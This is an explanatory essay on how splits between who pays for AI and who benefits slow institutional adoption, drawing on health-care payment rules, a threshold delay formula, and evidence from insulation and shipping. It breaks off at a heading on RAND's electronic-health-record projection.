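# How a split between who pays for AI and who benefits slows institutional adoption

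## What does it mean for one party to pay for AI and another to benefit?

A split incentive arises when the party that pays for or decides on a purchase is not the party that gains from it. Hospitals, public agencies and firms often face one when they buy artificial intelligence. The software comes out of one budget, but the money or time it saves goes to an insurer, another agency, the treasury, a different department or the staff. The buyer can therefore sensibly turn down a tool whose total benefits far exceed its price. Split incentives may slow the spread of AI through an economy, as may regulation, liability and the work of reorganising around a new tool.

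The textbook case of this split is rented housing, where energy researchers have written about it since 1980. If a landlord insulates a flat, the landlord pays for the work and the tenant, who pays the heating bill, keeps the saving. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency in buildings, points out that tenants often may not alter a building they do not own, and that a tenant who did pay for insulation would lose the money on moving out. So the flat stays uninsulated, although neither party has made a mistake. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a United Nations review of climate research, classes this as "misplaced incentives" and adds that the same thing can happen inside a fragmented organisation, when one office makes the investment and another saves on energy. Economists have since measured how far such splits hold back insulation and efficient appliances.

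A similar AI case comes from Portugal. Seringa, Hirata and colleagues (2025), in *Health Care Professionals and Data Scientists’ Perspectives on a Machine Learning System*, interviewed ten clinicians and three data scientists about software that would warn of worsening heart failure before the patient needed a hospital bed. One data scientist imagined a model that cut admissions by half, and said that Portuguese hospitals are paid according to the number of patients they admit. A hospital might therefore think the model very good and still conclude that using it made no financial sense. The example is hypothetical, and the interviewees did not describe a hospital that had refused such a model. The study is evidence that people close to these purchases see the incentive, but it does not show that the incentive has stopped a purchase.

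### Who decides, who pays, who gains and who loses

The two cases differ in who loses. In the rented flat, the landlord decides and pays, the tenant gains, and nobody is worse off if the landlord can recover the cost. In the heart-failure case, the hospital decides, pays and loses income, while the patients and whoever funds their admissions gain. It helps to ask separately who decides, who pays, who gains and who loses, because each can be a different party.

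Hospital managers may buy an AI tool, but clinicians largely determine whether it changes anything. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US body concerned with payment for health technology, held in May 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. One clinician there hoped that medicine would move past assistive AI. Assistive AI supports a professional who still does and bills the work, while autonomous AI completes the task without that professional. The clinician complained that assistive tools produced data and recommendations to manage between visits, taking time that could have gone to a billable visit. A group that loses billable time this way can leave a tool unused even after the hospital has paid for it. Participants spoke anonymously and the institute is committed to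 new payment models, so the account is best read as the opinion of informed insiders.

The benefits can also be spread across many parties. Eldridge and a colleague at the Urban Institute give the example of programmes that keep high-risk adolescents from committing crimes. The juvenile-justice system pays for most of such a programme, while the benefits spread to schools, health care and society at large. Each beneficiary has a small reason to want the programme and no responsibility for funding it.

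### Dilution, displaced income and timing

Dilution is a split in which the buyer receives only part of the gain from its purchase. The buyer's fraction of the gain is its capture share. A hospital that buys software to catch medication errors might avoid some costs itself while insurers avoid others. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from health-care leaders, describes a perception among them that technology requires money upfront with no guarantee of a share in the savings. A diluted buyer may still buy, and becomes more willing as the price falls. How long it waits depends on its capture share and on how fast costs fall, and a simple model can make this relationship exact.

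Displaced income is revenue that the buyer, or a group able to block the purchase, loses because the technology replaces work it was paid for. In the heart-failure example, a hospital that earns money from admissions would lose income by using the model even if it were free, so a falling price does much less to encourage adoption. Whether income disappears depends on local facts. In *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which reports interviews about AI for medical imaging, one expert described a tool that shortened the average hospital stay by a day. The hospital could fill the freed beds with new patients and raise its revenue. That hospital both pays and benefits, provided that more patients are waiting and each new one brings in money.

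In a timing split, the gain arrives in a later budget year or in another account. *The Wrong Pocket Problem*, by NEWDIGS, a health-policy programme at Tufts Medical Center, describes an American employer that covers its workers' medical costs directly and pays for the early detection and treatment of a worker's Alzheimer's disease. The savings come ten or fifteen years later, when the worker has changed jobs or moved to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Even a single organisation can face a timing split if it must justify each purchase within a year and the return takes three.

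In practice, purchases tend to combine these forms. According to PHTI, health systems that adopt clinical AI pay large licensing and set-up costs up front, while the returns are "often delayed, uncertain, and shared across multiple stakeholders," many of whom did not pay those costs.

### The wrong pockets problem

In the public sector, a split incentive is usually called the wrong pockets problem, in which one agency spends money and another agency saves money as a result. NEWDIGS traces the term to public finance and finds that it remains largely unfamiliar in health care, though the problem is common there.

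McCullough (2019), in *Declines in Spending Despite Positive Returns on Investment*, uses measles to illustrate the split. A county health department traces an outbreak, finds an unvaccinated person and prevents an infection. The department pays for the investigation, but the insurer, charity or family that would have paid for treatment saves many thousands of dollars. McCullough cites an estimate that each dollar spent on public health departments returned $67 to $88 in benefits to society, along with other studies that found smaller but still positive returns. Yet public health's share of US health spending had been falling since about 2000. McCullough attributes much of this puzzle to the "wrong pockets" problem, in which one party pays and another benefits, but the article is an opinion piece that does not test this explanation against others, such as the squeeze on budgets after the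 2008 recession. The estimated return also counts benefits to society as a whole, most of which do not reach the county's budget.

Eldridge argues that governments are especially exposed to this split because a corporation has authority over all its departments, whereas a federal government can only nudge states and a state has limited power over its counties. The contrast in formal authority is fair, but it leaves out internal budgets. A department head in a large firm can have as little interest in another department's savings as a county official has in savings elsewhere in government.

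### How payment rules create a split

Much of the evidence on AI comes from American health care, where the same tool can make or lose money for a hospital depending on how the hospital is paid. Three payment arrangements matter most.

Under fee-for-service, still the dominant arrangement in the United States, a provider receives a payment for each visit, test or procedure. A tool that adjusts blood-pressure medication between appointments makes some appointments unnecessary, which reduces billable work for the practice that bought it. By contrast, a tool that lets clinicians see more patients in the same hours raises income. PHTI warns that fee-for-service could therefore inflate spending on some AI while discouraging AI that reduces visits.

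Under capitation, a provider receives a fixed payment per patient per period, whatever care the patient uses. A provider that prevents an admission it would have had to fund keeps the money and loses little income from the care it avoided. It can still miss out on a long-term benefit if the patient moves to another provider or insurer before the benefit appears.

An accountable care organisation (ACO) falls between the two. It is a group of US providers that shares in savings, and sometimes losses, on the total cost of its patients' care. In the main Medicare version, members still receive ordinary fee-for-service payments, and the group may also receive a share of the savings if it meets quality and savings requirements (HPA, *Summary of 2026 PFS Final Rule Part II*, 2025). This weakens the fee-for-service incentive but does not remove it, because the doctor still loses the fee for a visit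 that does not happen and the group receives only part of what Medicare saves.

ACOs are now a large part of Medicare. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS estimates 14.3M Medicare beneficiaries are enrolled in an ACO for 2026* (2026) reports 511 organisations in the main programme. *Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, shows that 121 of them (24%) are on "one-sided" tracks, where they share savings but do not answer for losses. CMS also classifies 186 ACOs as high-revenue and 325 as low-revenue. High-revenue ACOs collect a large part of their own patients' Medicare spending, typically because they include a hospital. When software keeps a patient out of hospital, such a group may lose the admission fee in return for a share of the savings. A group of family doctors with no hospital gets its share without losing an admission fee. Two ACOs can therefore have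 quite different incentives to buy the same software.

### Adoption, use and depth of use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, both in how many use it and in how extensively they use it. A split between who pays and who benefits may affect only one of these, so it matters which one a statistic measures.

The most quoted figures on AI adoption count institutions. *Medicine is flying blind on AI*, in Medical Economics, reports that nearly 90% of US health systems use some sort of AI. A hospital with one scheduling algorithm counts the same as one that has rebuilt its chronic-disease care around software. Counts of individual users have a different problem, because they can include a doctor who consults a chatbot on a personal phone in a hospital that has bought no AI. That doctor pays little and keeps the time saved, so there is hardly any split between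 who pays and who benefits to slow that use.

Much of the effect of a split could be on how fully institutions use AI, which headline adoption figures don't show. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) describes how safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, adopted basic electronic health records but lagged in the advanced functions, and predicts the same pattern for AI. PHTI cites a survey, which predates today's AI, of 276 organisations with ACO contracts. Only a third had adopted digital tools for opioid addiction, and they used the tools to complement ordinary care, not replace it. Incentives may explain this, because ACO members keep their fee-for-service income and so lose less by adding to care than by replacing it. But a former ACO executive at the workshop blamed clinicians' resistance to changing how they work, even where the incentives favoured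 the technology.

### Why the gainers do not simply pay

A standard objection to this argument draws on Ronald Coase's work. His 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* argued that parties who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. On this view, if the insurer gains so much from the hospital's software, the insurer should pay for it.

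Suppose a prediction tool costs a hospital 100 a year and prevents admissions each year for which an insurer would have paid the hospital 500. Treating those patients would have cost the hospital 300. The hospital loses 500 in fees, saves 300 on care and spends 100 on the tool, so it is 300 worse off, while the insurer is 500 better off. Both would gain if the insurer paid the hospital more than 300 but less than 500 a year.

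Deals of this kind exist. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield Michigan, an insurer, gives providers incentives to use AI tools it considers high-value. *Valuing diagnostic AI* proposes a pricing model that would let payers reimburse hospitals for diagnostic software at a price still cost-effective for the payer. In property, owners and tenants can share the cost of an energy upgrade through a green lease, although Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, says such leases do not entirely solve the problem.

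The figures above also assume that the hospital can stop spending the 300. If the wards stay open and staffed and the hospital can cut only 100, it ends up 500 worse off and there is no surplus left. GO Lab, a research centre on public contracting at Oxford, notes in its definition of cashability that fewer emergency visits may free no money unless a service or facility closes. Some bargains that seem to have failed may never have had a surplus to share.

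When there is a surplus, the parties first have to agree on how much of it the tool produced. PHTI expects this to get harder as care moves from separate visits to continuous monitoring, because a patient's outcome will then depend on many interventions over a long period. An insurer that cannot tell whether the software, a new drug or a diligent nurse prevented a hospital admission has good reason to offer less for the software. Landlords have a milder version of this problem. Prospective tenants cannot easily see how well a flat holds its heat, so landlords find it hard to charge more rent for insulation.

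Writing and policing the contract then takes money and time. The public sector has tried to solve the wrong-pockets problem with pay-for-success contracts, in which outside funders finance a programme and get their money back with a profit if an evaluation shows that it met its goals. *Outcomes Funds for Economic Mobility* (Cohen, 2022) describes one contract across several institutions that took four years to arrange, which is too long for a software product that will be out of date within a year. Cohen was arguing for quicker pooled funds and so had a reason to stress the delay, but Carrillo (2017) also found that such programmes were fairly expensive to set up and monitor.

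Most providers also deal with several insurers. If a hospital runs a tool for all its patients, every insurer benefits whether or not it contributes, so each would prefer that the others pay. McCullough identifies this free-riding among the organisations that benefit from public health. The hospital could avoid this by running the tool only for the paying insurer's patients, but PHTI considers it impractical to redesign care for a subset of patients.

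The law rules out or discourages some of the payments that would close the gap between who pays for AI and who benefits. The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals or orders that a federal health programme will fund, so a drug company that stands to gain from a diagnostic tool cannot freely buy it for the doctors who prescribe its products. Accounting rules can have a similar effect. When an American state wants to test a new approach in Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, it must show that the test will not raise federal costs. Only savings to Medicaid count towards this requirement (Milbank Quarterly, 2026). A state that proposed to prevent falls among older people would get no credit for what Medicare saved on treating injuries, even though federal money pays for Medicare too.

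## How long can a split delay adoption, and when can it block it?

When no side payment closes the gap between who pays and who benefits, a buyer weighs only its own share of the gain against the price. Economists who study diffusion calculate the resulting delay using the threshold model, in which a buyer adopts a technology once its own benefit covers its own cost.

Paul David, an economic historian, built the model in the 1960s to explain why farmers in the American Midwest bought the mechanical reaper at such different times. Most economists then treated diffusion like an epidemic, assuming that a new technology benefited everyone and that people bought it as they heard about it. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, recalls assuming instead that every farmer already knew about the reaper. The machine cost the same on any farm but saved more labour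 on a large wheat farm, so large farms bought first. Smaller farms followed when the reaper became cheaper relative to labour and its design improved. A farmer without a reaper in 1840 might therefore have judged correctly that it was not worth buying. David wrote a general version of the model in 1969, published as *A contribution to the theory of diffusion* (2025).

Later evidence supports the model in part. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* adds the spread of farm sizes to David's model and reproduces the path of reaper adoption there from 1850 to 1870. But Olmstead and Rhode (1995), using new records of early American buyers, found that a surprising number were small farmers. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping let them spread the cost, so a farm's own acreage did not determine its threshold. Hospitals that bought software jointly could lower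 their thresholds in the same way. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, tested rival theories of adoption using data on computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering firms. They found strong evidence that firms adopted at different times because they stood to gain different amounts, and also that firms learned from earlier adopters. A threshold therefore explains only part of a typical delay.

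### The delay formula

Let B be the total gain from a year's use of a technology, C the cost of that year's use and s the buyer's capture share. The buyer adopts when

sB ≥ C.

A buyer that keeps the whole gain adopts once the cost has fallen to B. A buyer that keeps a quarter of the gain has to wait until the cost is a quarter of B. If the cost falls at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is C₀e^(−gt), the extra wait is the time the cost takes to fall from B to sB:

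delay = ln(1/s) / g.

The length of the delay doesn't depend on the total gain or the starting price. A tool worth ten million a year and a tool worth ten thousand have the same delay if their buyers keep the same share of the gain and their prices fall equally fast.

For a buyer with s = 0.25, ln(1/s) is 1.39. If the price halves every year, g is 0.69 and the delay is two years, the time two halvings take. If the price falls tenfold every year, g is 2.30 and the delay is about seven months. If the price falls by 10% a year, g is 0.105 and the delay is about 13 years.

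| Yearly fall in cost | Delay if the buyer keeps 50% | Keeps 25% | Keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 50% (halves) | 1 year | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 80% (fivefold) | 5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 90% (tenfold) | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |

Within this range, the speed of the price fall matters much more than the buyer's share. The figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the technology is too expensive at launch even for a buyer that keeps the whole gain. Suppose a tool with a total gain of 100 launches at a price of 40, and the price halves every year. A buyer that keeps the whole gain adopts at once, while one that keeps a quarter waits about eight months for the price to reach 25, instead of the upper limit of two years. If the tool launched below 25, the split would cause no delay.

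If the gain B also grows, at a rate h, the delay shrinks to ln(1/s)/(g + h). In the slow case, where the cost falls by 10% a year, a 10% annual rise in the gain cuts the delay from 13 years to about seven.

### How fast does the cost of AI fall?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, which means a delay of seven to ten months for a buyer who gets a quarter of the benefit. The rate varied widely with the score. On a test of hard science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the same buyer would wait about five months for the highest scores and two and a half years for the lowest.

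Other measures show slower declines in cost. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, halves every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. At a quarter share, the delays would be 2.2 and 3.1 years. Du tracks prices for classes of models whose quality changes over time, whereas the formula depends on the cost of doing the same job, so the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues fits it better. Costs fall more slowly still for an organisation that runs AI on its own computers. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. If nothing else changed, the delay at a quarter share would be three and a half years.

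The fast rates may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that part of the saving comes from distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. These tend to do better on tests than in general use, and models below a certain size may be unable to work well as agents.

A buyer that insists on the best model available faces a rising cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and generated more text per answer. This makes g negative in the formula. A buyer priced out at the start will adopt only if the gain grows faster than the cost. Even at the low end of that range, the gain would have to more than triple every year. The short delays in the table therefore apply to organisations for which last year's capability at this year's price is good enough.

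### Costs that do not fall

A hospital also has to connect the software to its records, train staff and change how they work. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, reports estimates by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. Let K be this integration cost, spread over the years of use, and suppose that it stays constant while the price falls. The buyer now adopts when

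sB ≥ C + K,

and the delay becomes ln[(B − K)/(sB − K)]/g. As K approaches the buyer's share of the gain, the delay grows without limit.

Suppose the total gain is 100, the buyer keeps 25 and the price halves every year. With no integration cost, the split delays adoption by two years. If the integration cost K is 20, a buyer that kept the full gain would adopt at a price of 80, while a buyer that keeps a quarter would adopt at a price of 5. The price takes four more years to fall that far. If K is 24, the delay is more than six years. If K is 25 or more, the buyer never adopts, although the technology would still produce a surplus of up to 75 a year.

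Under Brynjolfsson's ratio, a system's cost of 100 splits into 10 for hardware and 90 for everything else. If the system produces a total gain of 150, it is worth having overall, but a buyer that keeps half the gain receives only 75 and would lose money even if the hardware were free. The ratio comes from office computing a generation ago, and the figure for AI may be quite different. But wherever integration makes up most of the cost, cheaper software does little to make adoption worthwhile for a buyer that keeps a small share of the gain.

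Integration costs can also fall. Hall notes that suppliers often provide free training and low introductory prices, and adapt a product to new settings as they learn from early users. If K falls more slowly than the software price, the delay eventually depends mainly on K. Once the software is almost free, an integration cost that falls by 10% a year can still delay adoption by up to 13 years for a buyer who gets a quarter of the benefit.

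Falling prices give buyers another reason to wait, with or without a split. Karshenas and Stoneman distinguish whether a purchase would be profitable from whether it would be more profitable later. David's rule for a durable machine is that a firm should buy when the yearly gain equals the interest on the price plus the amount the price will drop if the firm waits. With interest at 5% and a price that halves yearly, the gain has to reach about 74% of the price, compared with 5% for a buyer that ignores the coming price cut. This waiting postpones every purchase, but it leaves the extra delay from a split at ln(1/s)/g, because a smaller share lowers the gain by the same proportion whether or not the buyer accounts for falling prices.

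A subscription removes much of this motive to wait, since a buyer who subscribes now still gets next year's lower price. But buyers have reason to delay integration work, because they cannot recover its cost if the tool disappoints. Hall explains that when benefits are uncertain, such sunk costs make it valuable to wait for more information.

### When even a free tool is too expensive

Displaced income adds another term. If L is the income the buyer loses each year by using the technology, the buyer adopts when

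sB − L ≥ C + K.

When sB is smaller than L, the left side is negative and no price above zero satisfies the condition. In the earlier example, the prediction tool saves the hospital 300 a year on care but costs it 500 a year in lost admission fees. The hospital would lose 200 a year even if the supplier gave the tool away, so falling AI prices cannot change its decision, however fast they fall.

The insurer keeps the 500, so society as a whole does not lose it. Because L reduces the buyer's gain but not the total gain, a tool with a large total gain can be a bad purchase for the buyer. Billing rules largely determine the size of L, so a payer, unlike a software supplier, can reduce it by changing what it pays for.

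The condition also has to hold for any other group that can block the tool, such as clinicians who would lose billable visits. They usually pay none of the purchase price, so their C is zero. But their L is positive, and if the hospital keeps all the savings, their share is zero.

### How different thresholds make an S-shaped curve

The number of users of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Differences in capture share can produce that curve even when every buyer is fully informed.

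Suppose each of 100 hospitals could use a tool that produces a total gain of 100, and the price starts at 100 and halves every year. The capture share a hospital needs in order to buy then falls from 100% to 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. If 10 hospitals have shares above 50%, 30 have shares between 25% and 50%, 40 between 12.5% and 25%, and 15 between 6.25% and 12.5%, the number of adopters rises from 10 after one year to 40, 80 and 95 in the next three. Even if no hospital changes its opinion of the tool, adoption grows fastest in the second and third years, because most hospitals have shares between 12.5% and 50%.

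David shows that if buyers follow a log-logistic distribution, which is common and bell-like, and the threshold falls steadily, adoption follows exactly the logistic curve that economists had fitted to diffusion data for years. The curve's steepness is the product of how fast the threshold falls and how similar the buyers are. If every buyer had the same small share, the split would move the whole curve to a later date without changing its shape. If shares vary widely, the split stretches the curve out, and it is hard to predict from early sales when the last buyers will adopt. Word of mouth can produce the same curve, so an S-shape alone is not evidence of a split.

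Adoption may not reach 100%, because hospitals whose share of the gain is below K, or below L, never adopt. David argues more generally in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that diffusion can remain incomplete even if every firm has full information for free.

David also describes how adoption might never start. In many industries, costs fall because suppliers gain experience from sales. If too few buyers adopt at the launch price, suppliers gain little experience, the price stays high and the remaining buyers have no reason to adopt, even though a temporary push would have started a self-sustaining process. The price of general-purpose AI models depends on demand from the whole economy, so one hesitant sector is unlikely to stop it from falling. Specialised software that only hospitals buy is more at risk of staying expensive, because a split that affects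 most hospitals also shrinks the market that would have brought the price down.

### Why better AI can widen the gap

In the delay formula, progress always shortens the wait by raising the gain or lowering the cost. But progress can also slow adoption when it displaces income, because a more capable tool may replace more of the work the buyer is paid for. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models this effect.

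A chest X-ray serves as their example. A radiologist interprets the image, writes a report and collects a fee. Fooken and colleagues call this paid interpretation a review, and its margin θ is the fee minus the value of the radiologist's time. AI capability, q, measures how good the software is relative to the difficulty of a typical report. As q rises, providers save A(q) per case on the tasks that AI assists, such as taking measurements, but AI also replaces x(q) paid reviews per case. The provider's gain is

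G(q) = A(q) − θx(q).

(Fooken and colleagues write s(q) for this gain and B(q) for the savings, letters that mean something else in the delay formula.)

Once software is capable enough to assist with a given radiology report, it saves the provider b = 1/4. It has to improve by a further δ = 1 before it can complete the report alone, because a radiologist can catch an assistant's errors but nobody checks an autonomous reader. At that point the provider still saves 1/4 but loses a margin of θ = 1/2, which leaves it 1/4 worse off than it was without the software.

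Reports vary in difficulty, which smooths out these jumps. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, then

G(q) = bΦ(q) − θeΦ(q − δ),

where Φ(q) is the share of reports that are easy enough for AI of capability q to assist with, Φ(q − δ) is the share it can complete alone, and e is the number of reviews per case that AI can eventually replace, here 1. The gain peaks at q = δ/2 + ln(b/θe)/δ, which is about −0.19. At that point AI can assist with 42% of reports and replace 12%. Beyond it, each improvement displaces more income than it saves. The gain reaches zero near q = 0.69, where AI can replace 38% of reports, and then tends towards −0.25. Providers who welcomed the early versions oppose the later ones.

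Opposition occurs only if θe > b, meaning that the income providers eventually lose exceeds everything they save. Opposition starts at a lower capability when AI displaces more reviews or the margin on each review is higher. It starts later when assistance saves more or when more time passes between assistance and autonomy.

In the model, a payer such as Medicare or a private insurer chooses the share of cases in which it will switch coverage to care that uses AI. Providers influence this decision through lobbying, advisory roles and public statements, so the payer weighs their gain alongside the value to patients. The table uses the model's numerical example and assumes that an independent body decides how many reviews must accompany the AI.

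| AI capability q | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Provider gain per case | Share of cases using AI: best for patients | Share the payer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | +0.03 | 42% | 43% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | +0.05 | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | −0.04 | 48% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | −0.18 | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | −0.24 | 55% | 39% |

While the AI mainly assists, providers use it slightly more than is best for patients. As it becomes autonomous, the share of AI use that is best for patients keeps rising, but the share providers choose falls. For even more capable AI, the chosen share recovers to about 46%, while the best share reaches 62.5%. Fooken and colleagues picked these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the direction of the changes matters, but the percentages are not forecasts.

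### What required reviews do

The payer may also control the review requirement. For instance, it could cover an AI reading of an X-ray only if a radiologist also writes a report. Each required review restores a margin of θ to the provider, so a payer influenced by providers requires more reviews than patients would choose to pay for. In the numerical example, the excess is up to one review for every six cases that use AI.

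These reviews compensate providers, which keeps them willing to use AI for longer. Adoption falls below the level that is best for patients only from about q = 1.01, instead of 0.69. Once the AI is capable enough for the full excess to apply, the reviews raise adoption by about three percentage points. But patients pay for them in every case that uses AI. In the example, patients lose more under this arrangement than when an independent body sets the requirement, at every level of capability. Someone who counted only how many scans pass through AI would see an improvement.

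Some required reviews protect patients, and in the model only reviews beyond what patients would want count as excess. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. In 2020 two American radiology bodies told the Food and Drug Administration that they supported assistive AI but opposed autonomous interpretation without a physician's confirmation. The model predicts this position from providers who earn a fee per reading. Doctors who doubted that the software worked reliably across hospitals would likely take the same position, and the bodies gave that doubt as their argument. Fooken and colleagues do not attribute a motive.

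### What the result depends on

The model assumes that fees stay fixed as AI improves. With the example's values, providers would gain at every level of capability if the review margin were 1/4 or less, so they would never turn against the AI. A payer could try to reach that margin by cutting the fee as the work became quicker. But the cut would cost providers money, and the model does not cover the dispute over it.

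The model also has a single organised provider group, which operates the AI and keeps the savings even after its paid reports disappear. Fooken and colleagues examine what happens if a hospital keeps the savings from cases that AI handles alone and only the radiologists are organised. Opposition then begins near q = 0.07, when AI can replace about 18% of reports, because the radiologists lose fees and get nothing in return. The model leaves out companies that could enter the market with AI and have no existing fees to protect. Such an entrant would have an L of zero, and its competition could make it harder for incumbents to hold adoption down.

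In the main version, providers expect the same gain from every case. If complex cases need more capable AI, the gap can narrow instead of widening, because a payer that quickly extends AI to harder cases reaches work that the software can help with but not yet take over.

Finally, the result holds only if providers earn money from each review they do. Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease displaces little income if it mainly reaches people who would otherwise go unscreened. A hospital that receives a fixed payment per case gains when AI removes a review, so the risk in the model is then too few reviews. Danish hospital doctors draw salaries based on hours, so an AI that reports normal chest X-rays does not directly take a fee from them. Fooken and colleagues used no data on actual adoption. They predict stronger opposition to autonomous AI where doctors earn a fee per reading than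 where they draw a salary, and researchers could test this by comparing countries.

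## How much did split incentives slow earlier technologies?

The threshold model gives the length of a delay if we know what share of the benefits the buyer captures. Researchers have come closest to measuring that share, or its effects, in the older cases of insulation, fuel-efficient ships and electronic health records.

### Insulation in rented homes

In *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption*, Gillingham, Harding and Rapson (2012) tested the landlord-and-tenant problem using the California energy commission's 2003 survey of 20,933 homes in the state. Owners lived in about three-quarters of them. They estimated how the chance that a home had insulation varied with whether its residents owned it and who paid for heating, allowing for differences in the building, the climate and the residents' income and education.

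Owner-occupied homes whose residents paid for heating were about 20% more likely than rented homes to have attic or ceiling insulation, and about 13% more likely to have insulation in the outside walls. Comparing rented homes with each other tests the split more directly, because landlords who pay the heating bill have a reason to insulate that other landlords lack. Rented homes where the tenant paid were 9% less likely to have wall insulation than those where the landlord paid, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and there was no significant difference for attics. Owner-occupiers who did not pay for their own heating were also 23% more likely to have attic insulation, although they had no bill to reduce, so the split probably doesn't explain the whole gap between owned and rented homes.

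The effect on energy use was much smaller than the gap in insulation. Gillingham and colleagues calculated that fully correcting the problem would save a renter with gas heating and cooling about 605 cubic feet of gas a year, when the average home used 32,572. They estimated that all the splits they studied added at most 2% to residential gas use and 1% to electricity use. They deliberately chose assumptions that would make the savings large, so these estimates are generous. The effect was small because only about a quarter of Californian homes were rented, many of those already had insulation, and adding insulation reduces a heating bill only moderately.

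An earlier calculation by Murtishaw and Sathaye (2006) found that some kind of split might affect 35% of American residential energy use. The two figures can both be right, because the 35% counts all the energy used where a split exists, while the 2% is an estimate of how much less people would use without it. The number of purchases that involve a split is therefore a poor guide to how much the split changes.

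The survey recorded which homes had insulation on one date, so it cannot show how many years the split delayed adoption. But insulation was an old product by 2003, and its price was not halving every year. In the threshold model, a split leaves a long-lasting gap in adoption under those conditions.

### Fuel-efficient ships

Shipping allows a more direct measurement of the capture share. Under a time charter, the charterer hires a ship by the day and pays for its fuel. An owner who invests in an efficient ship saves the charterer money, but benefits only if the charterer pays a higher daily rate. If a ship burns $1,000 less fuel a day than the average ship and its daily rate is $400 higher, the owner's capture share is 40%.

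Agnolucci, Smith and Rehmatulla (2014) estimated the 40% figure for Panamax bulk carriers, mid-sized ships that carry cargoes such as coal and grain. They used charters from 2008 to 2012 to measure how a ship's daily rate changed with its fuel spending relative to the fleet average, accounting for its age, its size and how far ahead the charterer had booked. Shi and Moutzouris (2026) still cite the 40% in their review of the field, *The economics of shipping decarbonisation*.

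In *Does fuel efficiency pay?*, Adland, Alger and colleagues got lower estimates from a larger sample of 9,136 charters, agreed between January 2001 and January 2016, for three sizes of ship. They objected that the earlier estimate came from a period when the supply of ships was badly out of line with demand, and that it compared every contract with the going rate for a one-year charter, although contracts ran from about three months to several years. They matched each contract to the market rate for its own length. The last column of the table applies the delay formula to an imaginary fuel-saving device whose cost falls by 10% a year, so its figures are illustrations and upper limits.

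| Ships and period | Source | Share of fuel saving reaching the owner | Delay at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panamax, 2008–2012 | Agnolucci and colleagues | about 40% | 9 years |
| Capesize (largest), 2001–2016 outside the boom | Adland and colleagues | 27% | 12 years |
| Handymax (smallest), same period | Adland and colleagues | 22% | 15 years |
| Panamax, same period | Adland and colleagues | 14% | 19 years |

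During the shipping boom from July 2003 to September 2008, the usual pattern reversed, and ships that burned more fuel earned higher rates. Adland and colleagues suggest that charterers wanted powerful engines because high rates made saving time worth more than saving fuel. This also makes the estimates for normal years less reliable. If charterers pay more for engine power in normal years too, and powerful engines burn more fuel, the estimates will understate the reward for efficiency.

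In shipping, the premium for efficiency varied by type of vessel. Climate Home News' *Why ship owners see little point in greener vessels* describes research by University College London and the Carbon War Room, a non-profit group, on charters in 2012. An efficient Capesize ship used about $1.5 million less fuel that year than an inefficient one, but its owner earned no premium. Owners of efficient Panamax ships got charter rates about 2% higher.

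Over a ship's whole life, the owner's share of the fuel savings is probably higher than any of these figures, because many ships spend much of their time on voyage charters, under which the owner pays for fuel and keeps the savings. Adland and colleagues add that customers may choose efficient ships first, which would leave those ships idle less often, but they had no data to test this.

Charterers also have trouble verifying fuel savings. Fuel use at sea depends on weather and speed, and the owner usually guarantees only a service speed and a rate of consumption. A charterer who doubts the promised saving will offer less for it, so poor information explains part of the low share. Better data on real fuel use could raise the share without changing who pays for fuel.

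A low share should make owners invest less, and it appears to. In a sample of 6,750 ships, Longarela-Ares, Calvo-Silvosa and Pérez-López (2020), in *The Influence of Economic Barriers and Drivers on Energy Efficiency Investments*, found that owners were less likely to have invested in the energy efficiency of ships on time charter. Ships were not assigned to contracts at random, however, so those on time charter may have differed in other ways.

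The consultancy CE Delft estimates in *The Fuel Efficiency of Maritime Transport* that about a quarter of the fuel-saving measures that would pay for themselves are out of practical reach. It attributes this mainly to split incentives, a lack of trusted data on new equipment and the cost of evaluating that equipment, so split incentives alone block less than a quarter of such measures. Some neglected measures, such as regular hull cleaning, need little capital and pay back within two years. *From Barrier to Enabler* (Kaparaki and Kontovas, 2026) reports that owners still adopt even cost-effective measures slowly and unevenly.

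### RAND's projection for electronic health records

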